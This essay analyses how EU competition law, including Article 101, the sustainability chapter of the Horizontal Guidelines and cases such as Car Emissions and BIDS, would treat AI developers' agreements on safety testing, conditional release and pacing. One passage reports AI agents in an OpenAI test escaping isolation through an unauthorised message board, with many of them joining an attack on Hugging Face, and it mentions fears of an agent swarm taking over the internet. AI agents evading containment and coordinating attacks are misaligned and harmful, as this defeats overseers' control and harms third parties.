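# The EU's competition guidance on sustainability agreements as a model for AI safety cooperation

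## EU competition law and the case for cooperating on AI safety

The main EU rule on agreements between competitors is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which bans agreements between firms that restrict competition unless they meet four conditions. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023), known as the Horizontal Guidelines, explain how the article applies to cooperation between competitors. Chapter 9 covers sustainability agreements, in which competitors cooperate for environmental or social ends. No chapter covers AI safety. In 2026, however, the heads of several frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) called for the industry to slow down for safety's sake, and one of them asked for relief from competition law so that rivals could coordinate on it.

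### The ban and the exception

The ban in Article 101(1) covers "undertakings", which the European Commission defines as entities engaged in an economic activity, whatever their legal form and however they are funded. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, a company with a public purpose written into its charter, but that status does not exempt it from Article 101.

The ban also requires some form of coordination, so it does not cover a company that acts alone. An agreement exists as soon as two or more undertakings express a common will to cooperate, even without a signed contract. A "concerted practice" is a looser form of coordination in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competing with practical cooperation and then behave accordingly on the market. AI developers make many of their safety commitments in public, often within hours of one another, and a public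 promise to slow down if others do the same comes close to coordination.

Coordination breaks the rules only if it also restricts competition, by object or by effect. A restriction by object is an agreement so harmful by nature that nobody needs to prove its actual effects, such as price fixing. To decide whether an agreement belongs in this category, an authority looks at its content, its objectives and its economic and legal context. The EU's Court of Justice wants the category kept narrow. An authority can rely on solid experience of similar agreements, or it can infer the harm from the agreement's specific features. The lack of much experience with AI safety agreements protects them only partly, because the Commission points out that it can treat a new agreement as a restriction by object even if it has never condemned a similar one.

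An authority may take the parties' good intentions into account but does not have to. It must consider any pro-competitive effects the parties raise if these are proven, relevant, specific to the agreement and significant enough to cast doubt on its harmfulness.

Every other agreement is unlawful only if it restricts competition by effect, meaning that it has, or is likely to have, an appreciable adverse impact on price, output, quality, variety or innovation in the market. Innovation probably matters most for AI. Developers who never discuss prices can still restrict competition if their agreement delays the release of better models.

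An agreement prohibited by Article 101(1) can still be exempt under Article 101(3) if it meets all four of that provision's conditions. It must produce efficiency gains, which the Treaty describes as improving the production or distribution of goods or promoting technical or economic progress. Consumers must receive a fair share of the benefit. The agreement, and each restriction in it, must be reasonably necessary to obtain that benefit. And it must not allow the firms to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned. The Commission holds that benefits can be weighed against restrictions only under Article 101(3), whereas US courts often weigh the two in deciding whether there is a violation.

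The order of these steps matters because the burden of proof shifts between them. Under Regulation 1/2003, the EU law that governs enforcement, the authority or private claimant who alleges a restriction must prove it, while firms that claim the exception must prove that they meet its four conditions. Developers defending a safety agreement under the exception would therefore need evidence of the value of preventing accidents that have not happened, and evidence that customers get a fair share of that value.

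They would also have to make this judgement themselves, in advance. Until 2004, firms could notify the Commission of an agreement and ask for an exemption. Regulation 1/2003 abolished that procedure, so firms now assess their own agreements, usually with outside lawyers, and bear the risk if their assessment is wrong. The Commission can still issue an informal guidance letter on a novel agreement that firms describe to it, but no firm has a right to one.

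The Commission can fine an undertaking up to 10% of its total turnover in the preceding business year for breaching EU competition law. A parent company that exercises decisive influence over a subsidiary forms a single undertaking with it, so the maximum fine for Google DeepMind would be based on the turnover of its parent, Alphabet. Customers and competitors can also sue for damages in national courts. An unlawful agreement is automatically void, so if a developer broke an unlawful promise to hold back a model, the others could not enforce the promise in court.

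### What the guidelines are worth in law

The Horizontal Guidelines are meant to make self-assessment easier. They replaced guidance from 2011 and have chapters on the common types of cooperation: joint research, joint production, purchasing, selling, exchange of information, technical standards, standard contract terms and sustainability. The European Commission warns firms that the guidelines are not a checklist to apply mechanically, and that each case depends on its own facts.

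The guidelines are not legislation, but they limit the Commission's own discretion. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about the Commission's guidelines on fines, the Court of Justice held that the Commission cannot depart from its published rules of conduct without giving reasons compatible with principles such as equal treatment. The guidelines do not bind the courts, which interpret the Treaty for themselves, and in *Expedia* (2012) the Court held that a Commission notice on minor agreements did not bind national competition authorities either. A developer that followed the guidelines closely could therefore be fairly confident that the Commission would not act against it, but it would have less protection if a smaller rival sued in, say, a German court and argued that the Commission had misread the Treaty. Future guidance on AI safety would have the same limits unless the EU legislated.

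### Why AI developers want to coordinate

Developers argue that a company that slows down alone loses customers and talent to those that do not, while others still build the dangerous models. One leading developer has stated publicly that it would expect to slow down or pause temporarily if others near the frontier verifiably did so too. An article on Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, quotes that statement and treats a coordinated pause as the most acute form of the problem with antitrust, as competition law is known in the US. Such a pause is useful for safety because it stops participants from racing ahead of one another, but competition law exists to protect that rivalry.

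Milder cooperation also raises antitrust concerns. Anthropic has urged regulators to issue guidance on which forms of safety coordination existing antitrust laws permit, and another Lawfare article proposes legislative and regulatory safe harbours for it in the United States. It is hard to judge from outside how much cooperation the law has deterred, because the complaint comes mostly from the companies and from people who favour cooperation, and a company that does not want to slow down could use the law as an excuse. Still, legal uncertainty alone can deter cooperation, since a company's lawyers may advise against a meeting even if they think a fine is unlikely.

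By July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including senior executives, had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026).

That same month, about 1,200 AI agents (programs that pursue tasks on their own) found an unauthorised message board during an OpenAI test in which they should have remained isolated. Around 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Both figures come from the evaluation organisation METR and appear in Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026). Anthropic has admitted to similar but less severe incidents in its own evaluations.

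In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. One reason is the July attack, which makes him worry that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar failings could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The other is that AI now helps to build the next generation of AI, which has made progress drastically faster since roughly the summer. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies take adequate time to make models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it, not that companies halt training. He argues that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

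His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each company gives a team of third-party evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check safety practices, report incidents and help assess both models and the processes that produce them. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, without waiting for others.
2. *Democratic coordination.* Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
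3. *Global coordination.* The United States and other democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allows. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four ascending levels here, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

Article 101 applies very unequally to these. Anthropic's decision to admit evaluators is unilateral, and treaties between governments are not agreements between undertakings, but coordination among developers falls squarely within the article. Amodei recognises the difficulty under US law, writing that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". In a footnote, which Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reproduces, he specifies "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions".

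Accounts of the request differ on what the waiver would cover. Miller's (2026) *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* describes permission for competing developers to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes a narrow waiver for coordinating on safety measures and also reports resistance in Washington. A joint limit on pace would restrict competition far more than a common test for dangerous capabilities, which leaves developers free to compete on almost everything.

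A US antitrust waiver would not exempt AI developers from EU competition law. The Court of Justice held in *Wood Pulp* (1988) that the EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements covers those made outside the EU if the firms carry them out within it, and the big American developers all sell there. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, observes that Amodei's essay never mentions Europe, although the EU's AI Act has since August 2025 required developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to conduct adversarial testing, mitigate those risks and report serious incidents.

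Amodei would prefer legislation. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, a hostile opinion piece in The American Conservative, quotes him calling regulation of all US frontier developers the most effective method of pacing. Because laws take time, he urges companies to set voluntary standards together in the meantime, in a passage that appears in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed five principles for a statute, including speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves.

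EU competition law treats the two routes differently. According to the European Commission, Article 101 does not apply to conduct that national legislation requires of firms, though the courts have interpreted this exception narrowly. It does apply when public authorities only encourage firms to cooperate, even if the aim is to reach a public policy goal through self-regulation. Voluntary standards adopted in the "meantime" would therefore have to comply with Article 101 even if a government supported them.

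### Three agreements to test

Whether they would pass depends on what the developers agree to. Three hypothetical agreements serve as examples from here on, starting with the one that restricts competition least.

In the *testing standard*, developers adopt a common minimum set of safety tests and run them before releasing a model. They might all test whether a model helps with making biological weapons or tries to evade human control. Each developer remains free to test more, train whatever it likes and decide what to do about a bad result. Meeting the standard takes money and perhaps some weeks, which may burden a small company more than a large one.

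Under the *conditional release agreement*, developers agree not to release models above a stated capability level until their safeguards meet a stated standard. Suppose the level is the ability to break into well-defended computer systems without human help. A developer whose model reaches it must hold the model back until its protections against misuse meet the standard, even if customers are waiting and its own staff think the risk acceptable. Holland & Knight sketches a similar scheme of "capability checkpoints" as one way developers could coordinate. Developers can continue training, but they give up part of their freedom to compete to be first to market.

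In the *pacing agreement*, developers agree to slow or cap the growth of model capability or of training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. They might agree, for example, that no one's largest training run will more than double in size within a year. This restricts the race to build better models, which is the main way these companies compete. Holland & Knight warns that a US court could treat such a deal as an agreement to restrict output, which US law prohibits outright when that is its only purpose.

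The later agreements also require the developers to reveal more. Checking a cap on compute requires knowing something about rivals' training plans. The European Commission treats the disclosure of commercially sensitive information between competitors as a danger in its own right, because it makes collusion easier. Embedded evaluators might ease this problem if they could confirm compliance without passing the details to rivals.

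None of the eight specific chapters of the Horizontal Guidelines was written with AI safety agreements in mind. The Commission addressed a comparable uncertainty about green cooperation by writing a chapter on sustainability agreements between competitors. It cited its commitment to the European Green Deal, the EU's programme of climate and environmental policy, and included a soft safe harbour for sustainability standards that meet six conditions. Should it do the same for AI safety?

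## What the sustainability chapter covers, and whether AI safety already falls within it

If the existing chapter already covers AI safety, the European Commission has less reason to write new guidance. Whether the chapter does so depends on what the Commission means by a sustainability objective, a term that now includes much more than the original environmental aims.

### From environmental agreements to sustainability agreements

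The Commission's 2001 guidelines on cooperation between competitors had a separate chapter on environmental agreements, most of it about environmental standards. The term "environmental agreements" had a narrow meaning at the time. In a policy paper, the European Commission (2002) used it for agreements in which stakeholders commit to reducing pollution or pursuing other environmental objectives.

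The European Commission dropped the chapter from the next edition, in 2011. It explained in a footnote that environmental standards fitted better in the chapter on standardisation, and that firms should assess other environmental agreements under whichever chapter matched their form, such as research, production or commercialisation. Article 101 did not change. From 2011 to 2023, environmental agreements were in roughly the same position as AI safety agreements today. The ban and the exception applied to them, but no chapter explained how to treat their particular aims.

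Competition Policy International (2022) describes companies that held back from sustainability agreements for fear of antitrust liability. On 1 March 2022 the European Commission published draft Horizontal Guidelines that restored a dedicated chapter, now covering sustainability in general. Holmes (2022), in *Revised draft Horizontal Guidelines on Sustainability Agreements*, a submission with the environmental law charity ClientEarth, welcomed the draft's "relatively broad definition of sustainability". Others thought the draft too cautious and hoped for a fundamental change in how the Commission assesses such agreements. Colangelo (2024), in *The EU Commission's Guidelines on Horizontal Cooperation Agreements*, treats the topic as part of a larger debate over whether competition law should serve non-economic aims at all.

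The Commission took six extra months to consider the comments, JD Supra reports, and the guidelines as a whole grew from 72 pages to 167. It adopted the final text on 1 June 2023. Gassler (2023), in *The New Sustainability Chapter in the Horizontal Guidelines*, compared the draft and final versions and found no fundamental change of position, though he lists many smaller changes.

Some of these changes favour companies that want to cooperate. The Commission added compliance with binding international treaties to its examples of harmless cooperation. If two chapters apply to an agreement and conflict, firms may now rely on whichever suits them better, except for sustainability standards, which have their own rules. The Commission also revised the soft safe harbour. It dropped the requirement for a monitoring system, and a standard that raises prices significantly can now qualify if the participants'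 combined market share is no more than 20%.

Other changes are stricter. The Commission's draft described certain agreements as "not raising" competition concerns, but the final text calls them only "unlikely" to raise them. Gassler takes this as allowing for a different conclusion. The Commission also made clear that agreements limiting the participants' output do not count as sustainability standards. It added a new example of a restriction by object, an agreement to develop technology no further than the minimum sustainability standards that the law requires.

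### What counts as a sustainability objective

In Section 9.1, the European Commission describes sustainable development as society's ability to use today's resources without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their needs. It says this covers economic, environmental and social development, including labour and human rights. Sustainability objectives therefore include, "but [are] not limited to", a long list of aims ending in "etc.", among them addressing climate change, reducing pollution, upholding human rights, ensuring a living income, "fostering resilient infrastructure and innovation", reducing food waste and ensuring animal welfare.

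The Commission links this definition to the United Nations' 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development, which all UN member states adopted in 2015 and which has 17 goals and 169 targets. A footnote gives examples, such as ending hunger, access to clean energy and resilient infrastructure. The Commission does not require an objective to match a UN goal. No goal or target mentions AI, but a few are relevant to AI safety. For example, one target calls on countries to strengthen early warning and management of national and global health risks, and testing whether a model helps people engineer a pathogen would contribute to that.

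The Commission defines a sustainability agreement as any agreement between competitors that pursues a sustainability objective, whatever form the cooperation takes. The industry does not matter either, so AI developers who agreed to a standard for the energy efficiency of data centres would clearly have made a sustainability agreement. The definition is harder to apply only when their aim is to stop models from causing harm.

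The Commission's reasons for allowing such cooperation fit that aim rather well. It argues that producers and consumers do not sufficiently consider the harm their decisions do to others, such as pollution, which economists call a negative externality. Similarly, a developer that releases a dangerous model earns the revenue while other people bear most of the risk. The Commission prefers to correct such failures through regulation and regards agreements between firms as a secondary remedy where regulation leaves a gap. For AI, the size of that gap depends on how much the AI Act already requires.

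### Agreements outside Article 101(1)

An agreement that does not harm price, quantity, quality, choice or innovation raises no competition concern, whatever its aim. In Section 9.2, the European Commission gives four examples of sustainability agreements that will generally pass this test, and notes that there may be others. All four come from environmental and social policy, so the AI counterparts suggested here are analogies.

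Companies may agree to comply with precise requirements in a binding international treaty, such as a ban on child labour or on logging certain tropical woods, when a signatory state has not fully implemented or enforced them. The agreement must have no other aim, and it must require the participants, their suppliers or their distributors to comply.

AI safety has no good counterpart at present, because no treaty prescribes tests for AI models or caps training compute. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, places general duties on the states that join it and lets each state choose how to deal with private companies. The conventions on chemical and biological weapons are closer, since they forbid states from helping others make such weapons. Developers could argue that they are only carrying out those conventions if they jointly commit to stop their models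 from giving this kind of help. But that argument is uncertain, because the conventions are addressed to states and have no precise rules about what a model may answer.

The category could become important if governments concluded a treaty on AI. The Commission accepts that firms may comply by "preventing, reducing or eliminating" production or imports that breach the treaty, although agreements to stop producing something are otherwise among the most suspect. If a treaty contained a precise ban on AI-assisted bioweapons, or even a cap on training compute, developers could probably agree to comply with it even if one signatory had failed to enforce it.

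Agreements about companies' internal conduct generally fall outside the EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements because they do not concern economic activity. The Commission mentions eliminating single-use plastics from offices, limiting building temperatures and printing fewer documents. AI developers could similarly agree to protect employees who report safety problems, or to run background checks on staff with access to model weights, the files that contain a trained model.

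The analogy does not extend to the use of AI inside the company. Developers use their own models to build the next generation, so a joint limit on internal use would affect innovation even if customers never saw the models. An agreement to admit outside evaluators resembles internal conduct if the evaluators only observe and report on safety practices, but it affects competition if they can delay a release or carry information from one company to another.

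Competitors may set up a database of general information about which suppliers respect labour rights or use sustainable processes, provided that no one is required to buy from particular suppliers or avoid others. The same applies to information about distributors. The Commission warns participants not to identify their own current or future suppliers, because this could reveal their plans to rivals.

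AI developers could compile an ordinary sustainability database on working conditions at the firms that label their training data. For safety, they could record which cloud providers meet certain security standards, or which resellers check their customers. But most of the information developers would like to share concerns their own models, such as ways to bypass safeguards, accidents during testing and dangerous capabilities, and the Commission's example does not extend to such information. General information on a known weakness may be harmless, but results for an unreleased model could reveal when a rival plans to launch it. The guidelines' chapter on information exchange covers that risk.

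Companies may run joint campaigns to make customers aware of the environmental impact "or other negative externalities" of what they consume, as long as they do not jointly advertise particular products. This category has the clearest AI counterpart because its wording extends beyond the environment. Developers could campaign together about fraud with cloned voices or the danger of relying on chatbots for medical advice. They could probably also publish a joint statement on catastrophic risk. The protection would weaken if a campaign included promises about future releases, since rivals could use those to coordinate.

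None of these categories covers the testing standard, which sets requirements for products, or the conditional release and pacing agreements, which affect what developers sell and when. The testing standard could still fall outside the ban under the general principle if the tests were cheap and quick enough to have no appreciable effect on price, choice or innovation.

### Whether preventing an AI catastrophe counts

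The other route is to treat AI safety agreements as sustainability agreements and assess them under the rest of the chapter. Developers could argue that the definition already allows this. The list of objectives is open-ended, and an engineered pandemic or an attack on power grids would damage things on it, including human rights and resilient infrastructure. The EU's AI Act supports this argument because its definition of systemic risk, quoted in DLA Piper's *Algorithm to Advantage*, covers foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security and fundamental rights. A developer could therefore describe a test for systemic risk as a way of upholding human rights without departing far from the wording of either text.

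Commentators have also called the definition broad. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The New EU Horizontal Cooperation Antitrust Rules* (2023) notes that it covers social as well as environmental objectives. This is only modest support for including AI safety, because the post's examples are labour and human rights, and neither the post nor Holmes's submission was about AI.

The narrower reading relies on the chapter's purpose, which the European Commission ties to the Green Deal in Chapter 1. Murray (2023), in *Setting A Standard for Sustainability Guidance*, sees the final chapter as reflecting the Commission's determination to help address climate change and make room for green cooperation. Kloub, Carroll and Dainesi Signoret (2023), in *Sustainability Agreements in the EU*, also introduce the chapter through the Green Deal and the move to a net zero economy.

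The examples also suggest that AI safety falls outside the definition. Lawyers often read an open-ended list as covering only things of the same kind as those it names. Most of the Commission's examples, such as emissions, wages, waste and the treatment of animals, concern how firms make goods and how people consume them. AI safety mainly concerns what a product might do once it exists, or what someone might do with it, and product safety and security law usually covers those risks. The definition also begins with the use of resources, and a model that helps an attacker does not use up a resource that future generations need.

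The argument that AI safety has little to do with resource depletion is weak, since the same is true of a living income and animal welfare, and the Commission lists both. The Green Deal does not settle the matter either. Chapter 1 explains why the Commission wrote the sustainability chapter but does not confine it to climate policy, and the Commission's own summary of the Green Deal includes a "fair and prosperous society". The point about product safety is harder to answer. The Commission lists healthy food, so it does not exclude harm from products altogether, but a model that evades human control poses a very different problem from unhealthy food.

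On the wording alone, the open reading is better, though it is more convincing for some agreements than for others. A common test for help with biological weapons fits easily among the social objectives because it protects public health. A pacing agreement fits badly because the same list includes fostering innovation. The Commission has not tested the point. The Dutch law firm De Brauw (2025) reported in December 2025 on two recent informal guidance letters, both about joint purchasing, and on an opinion about agriculture. A developer's lawyers could reasonably argue that AI safety is a sustainability objective, but they could not advise their client to rely on that argument.

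### No new exemption

Even if the Commission accepted that the chapter covers AI safety, developers would gain less than they might expect. The Commission states that sustainability agreements "are not a distinct category" under Article 101, and that firms cannot escape the article's ban simply by referring to a sustainability objective. Participants in an agreement that restricts competition must still prove that it meets the four conditions of Article 101(3). The chapter explains how to apply those conditions to sustainability benefits, including collective benefits that also reach people who do not buy the product.

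The European Parliament and the Council have exempted some agreements from the ban through legislation. For example, Article 210a of the EU's regulation on agricultural markets exempts certain agreements between farmers to exceed the legal sustainability standards. The Commission can also adopt block exemption regulations, which exempt whole classes of agreement that meet set conditions. According to the Commission's 2004 guidelines on what is now Article 101(3), agreements under a block exemption are valid and enforceable even if they restrict competition, and national courts cannot hold them invalid in private lawsuits, a protection that Chapter 9 does not offer.

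The Court of Justice has also accepted that a restriction may fall outside Article 101(1) if it is inherent in the pursuit of a legitimate objective and proportionate to it. On this basis it upheld a Dutch bar rule against partnerships between lawyers and accountants in *Wouters* (2002) and anti-doping rules for swimmers in *Meca-Medina* (2006). Berg (2022) concluded from the draft guidelines that the Commission was not prepared to apply this reasoning to sustainability agreements in general. The Court has since ruled, in *European Superleague Company* (2023), that the reasoning does not apply to restrictions by object. Frontier AI developers also have no equivalent of the bar or the sports authorities, which had the task of regulating their members.

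Much cooperation on AI safety does not need the sustainability chapter. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), a paper on US antitrust law, names joint safety testing, information sharing and resource pooling as useful forms of cooperation. In the EU, the guidelines' chapters on research, information exchange and standardisation apply to these whatever their purpose. Two developers who jointly research how to detect deception in models could use the block exemption for research agreements if they met its conditions, as could two carmakers researching a cleaner engine.

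For other agreements, being classified as a sustainability agreement has some practical value. The Commission has committed to giving informal guidance on novel questions about individual sustainability agreements, but has made no such commitment to developers with other kinds of agreement. An authority must also take a sustainability objective into account when it decides whether an agreement restricts competition by object, though this advantage is limited because the objectives of any agreement are already part of that assessment.

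The testing standard would benefit most from falling within the sustainability chapter, because developers could then use the soft safe harbour. Otherwise they would have to rely on the chapter on standardisation, which the Commission wrote largely with technical compatibility in mind. The testing standard is closer in form to a sustainability standard, since it does not make different products work together and can specify a goal while leaving each developer to choose its own methods. The conditional release and pacing agreements would benefit least, because an authority could treat both as limits on output, which the Commission excludes from the soft safe harbour.

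## Agreements that limit output or technical progress

The European Commission is least tolerant of sustainability agreements that competitors use to produce less or develop technology more slowly. This matters for AI safety because developers may want to agree to hold a model back or train its successor more slowly.

### What the Commission excludes

The European Commission lets competitors agree on ambitious changes to what they sell. Its examples of sustainability standards include phasing out plastics and fossil fuels and replacing coal-fired steelmaking with a cleaner process. In the same paragraph, however, it excludes from this category agreements that limit the participants' "output of the products concerned by the agreement".

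These two statements seem to conflict, because a company that phases out plastic packaging cuts its output of that packaging to zero. The Commission does not explain how they fit together. The most plausible reading is that a standard may settle which kinds of product the participants sell, but not how much they sell. Steelmakers who agree to abandon coal can each still make as much steel as they like by other methods. If they agreed instead that each would make 10% less steel, they would also reduce emissions, but customers would have less steel and pay more for it.

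An agreement that loses the status of a standard can still be lawful. The Commission says in a footnote that agreements limiting output need an individual assessment under Article 101. That assessment is likely to be strict, because Article 101(1) lists agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment" among its examples of prohibited agreements.

The Commission also treats a sustainability standard as a restriction by object if competitors agree on the prices of compliant products or on how to pass the standard's costs on to customers, or if they agree to put direct pressure on rivals to stop selling non-compliant products. Developers who adopted the testing standard could not, for example, agree on a common surcharge to pay for the tests, or jointly press another company to withdraw a model it had released without testing.

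The Commission's last example, an agreement to hold technology at the legal minimum, comes from a cartel case of its own, *Car Emissions*.

### The *Car Emissions* case

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, which harm people's lungs. Carmakers can remove most of these gases by injecting a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust. They have to weigh cleaner exhaust, which uses more AdBlue, against the space the AdBlue tank takes up and how often it needs refilling.

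From June 2009 to October 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, coordinated these choices at regular technical meetings. They agreed on the size of AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills, reached a common understanding of how much AdBlue an average car would consume, and exchanged commercially sensitive information on these points. Each company could therefore be confident that the others would not offer a diesel car that cleaned its exhaust better than the law required, although the technology to do so existed.

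In July 2021 the Commission decided, in case AT.40178, that the carmakers' agreement not to compete on how well their cars cleaned exhaust gases was a restriction by object. It treated the agreement as a limit on technical development. The Commission had never before condemned a cartel on that ground alone, without any price fixing, market sharing or customer allocation. The case was separate from the scandal over the software that Volkswagen used to cheat in emissions tests.

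The Commission imposed fines of about €875 million, roughly the billion dollars reported in Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. Volkswagen's share was about €502 million and BMW's about €373 million. Daimler would have owed about €727 million but paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission reduced the fines by 20% because the case was the first of its kind. All three companies admitted their part and settled, and the EU courts have not ruled on the Commission's reasoning.

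The Commission also told the carmakers which parts of their cooperation raised no concerns. They could standardise the filler neck of the AdBlue tank, discuss quality standards for AdBlue and jointly develop a software platform for dosing it. None of this determined how clean any company's exhaust would be. By analogy, AI developers could agree on a common format for incident reports or build testing software together, provided that each still decided how safe to make its models.

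The nearest AI equivalent to the cartel would be an agreement among developers not to do more safety testing than the AI Act requires. Roger Alford, a law professor and former senior official in the US Justice Department's antitrust division, warns in Clubic that a collective decision not to deploy safety measures could expose developers to accusations of manipulating quality. Competition law already supports AI safety in such cases, because it protects a developer's incentive to be safer than its rivals.

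*Car Emissions* is harder to apply to an agreement to slow down capabilities. The carmakers agreed to do less for the public than they could have done, whereas developers who slowed down would say that they were doing more. This difference would help the developers explain their motives and argue that the public benefits, but it would not show that their agreement left technical development unrestricted. Customers value more capable models, for example in programming and medical research, and a joint limit would replace competition on that performance with an agreement, as the carmakers' deal did for exhaust cleaning.

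### When a genuine aim casts doubt

The European Commission will examine a sustainability agreement's effects, rather than treat it as a restriction by object, if the participants can substantiate that its main object is a sustainability objective and this casts reasonable doubt on whether the agreement is harmful by its very nature. It will not do so if they use the agreement to disguise price fixing, market sharing, customer allocation or "limitation of output or innovation".

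A sustainability initiative can become cover for a cartel. In 2011 the Commission fined Procter & Gamble and Unilever a total of about €315 million for fixing the prices of washing powder. The cartel grew out of a joint initiative to reduce the environmental impact of detergents, which gave the companies a legitimate reason to meet but did not require them to discuss prices.

The participants must also show that they are really pursuing the objective, because the Commission says that this must not be uncertain. A system for monitoring and enforcing a standard counts in their favour. AI developers could therefore cite embedded evaluators as evidence of good faith, if the evaluators checked compliance with the agreement and not just each company's general safety practices.

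The participants gain a limited advantage, because the authority would have to prove the agreement's effects, which takes much more work than condemning it by its nature. The authority would consider the participants' market power, how much of the market they cover, how far they have given up independent decision-making and what sensitive information they exchange. Market power and coverage would count heavily against an agreement among all the leading AI developers, so the developers might still have to rely on the exception in Article 101(3).

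The Commission bases the rule on *Generics (UK)*, a 2020 Court of Justice case. GlaxoSmithKline had paid makers of generic medicines to delay their versions of paroxetine, an antidepressant, and had let them sell limited quantities of its product in the meantime. The companies argued that patients had benefited. The Court accepted that such benefits can raise reasonable doubt, but not if they are minor or uncertain.

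The Commission applies this ruling only "by analogy", and the analogy is loose. In *Generics* the companies claimed that their agreements had made the market more competitive. Cleaner air or a safer AI model is a different kind of benefit, and a court could decide to consider it only under Article 101(3).

The Court had taken that view in *Beef Industry Development Society* (*BIDS*, 2008). Ireland's beef processors had far more capacity than they needed, and a study for the government and the industry had recommended closing plants. The ten main processors formed a society and planned to cut capacity by about a quarter. Some would close their plants, and those that remained would compensate them through a levy on each animal they slaughtered. The levy was higher for animals above a processor's usual share, which made growth expensive. Processors that left would stay out of beef processing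 in Ireland for two years.

The society argued that it was rescuing an industry in crisis and making it more efficient. The Court still held that the plan restricted competition by object, because the processors were replacing the risks of competition with cooperation. An agreement can have an anticompetitive object even if it also has legitimate aims, and the Court said that such aims could count only under the exception. It left the Irish courts to apply the exception, but the society dropped its case in 2011 before they ruled on it.

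The Commission's rule is compatible with *BIDS* if an agreement's aim serves as evidence of what the agreement does, and not as an excuse for it. For example, an agreement among food manufacturers to use smaller boxes may look like a plan to give customers less, until they show that they are only removing empty space. The Irish processors' aim did not remove the suspicion, because they wanted less capacity and obtained it by paying competitors to close.

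### The three agreements under these rules

The testing standard is unlikely to be a restriction by object. It sets a minimum and leaves each developer free to test more, whereas the carmakers in effect set a maximum. The tests may delay a launch by some weeks, but this is a side effect of checking the product, and a developer that works faster can launch sooner. That could change if developers also agreed on common launch dates or promised not to advertise results beyond the common minimum, because they would then be limiting competition on timing or on safety itself.

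The conditional release agreement is harder to classify because a delayed release has features of a limit on output, a quality requirement and a limit on innovation. While a developer holds its model back, customers cannot buy it, so its output is zero. But limits on output normally harm customers by making a product scarce, and here each developer can still sell as much as it likes of its existing models, and of the new one once its safeguards pass.

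This makes the agreement look more like a quality requirement. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who has not endorsed the call for a slowdown, compared AI models to cars. According to Clubic, he sees a great difference between refusing to build better cars and refusing to sell faster ones until they are safe. On this view, a developer that waits for its safeguards to pass is like a carmaker that will not sell a fast car until its brakes work.

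A quality requirement can still slow innovation. A developer that has to wait before selling a new model earns less from being first to build it, so it has less reason to invest. Some customers would also lose a useful tool, since a model that can break into computer systems can help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do.

The agreement's effect on competition depends on what a developer must do to end the delay. If each developer can meet the safeguard standard alone, at its own speed and by its own methods, the one with the best safeguards launches first, and some of the competition shifts from capability to safety. If no one knows how to meet the standard, or a developer needs its rivals' consent, the agreement is in effect a joint ban on new models. Calling it a standard would not help, just as reaching their agreement at technical meetings did not help the carmakers.

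Developers can also support their claim to a genuine aim by limiting the agreement to models with a specific capability, such as breaking into well-defended systems without human help. They can then show that they are restricting competition only where they see a particular danger. A calendar date weakens that claim, because an agreement not to release anything before 1 June lets every participant know when the others will be absent from the market, whatever their models can do.

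A time limit reduces the harm from an agreement, which matters when an authority assesses effects or applies the exception, but a short agreement can still restrict competition by object. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the Court of Justice held that even a single meeting between competitors can be enough for unlawful coordination. A limit would be more useful if it ended each delay automatically unless evaluators identified a specific unresolved danger, because developers could not prolong the delay for commercial reasons. However, a dangerous model might go on sale because the evaluators had run out of time.

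The pacing agreement would probably be a restriction by object. A cap on training compute limits investment, a cap on capability limits technical development, and the Treaty mentions both. Developers could correctly argue that a compute cap still lets them compete on price, products and getting more out of the same compute, but the more successfully they did so, the less the cap would slow progress and the less safety it would provide.

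The Commission's tolerance of phase-outs does not help the pacing agreement much either. When manufacturers abandon plastic packaging, customers can still buy packaging, companies compete to make the cleaner kind, and the environment benefits because customers switch to it. Under the pacing agreement, developers would offer no safer substitute for the more capable models they had postponed, and customers would keep the older ones for longer. The agreement would produce safety only to the extent that developers competed less. It therefore resembles the agreement in *BIDS*, where the benefits also came from the restriction itself.

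An agreement among AI developers to slow down would differ from *BIDS* in two important ways. The Irish beef processors mainly wanted to solve their own problem, whereas developers would be trying to protect people outside the industry. Competition would also eventually have closed the least efficient beef plants without an agreement, but it gives no developer a reason to slow down alone. Both differences could help the developers under Article 101(3). They are less likely to prevent a finding of restriction by object, because they explain why the developers want to restrict competition without casting doubt on whether they do.

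Developers could also argue that the Commission withholds the benefit of reasonable doubt only from agreements that "disguise" a limit on innovation, and that a sincere pacing agreement disguises nothing. The wording allows this reading, but it would treat an open limit on innovation more leniently than a hidden one. It is also hard to reconcile with *BIDS*, where the Irish processors were open about wanting to reduce capacity.

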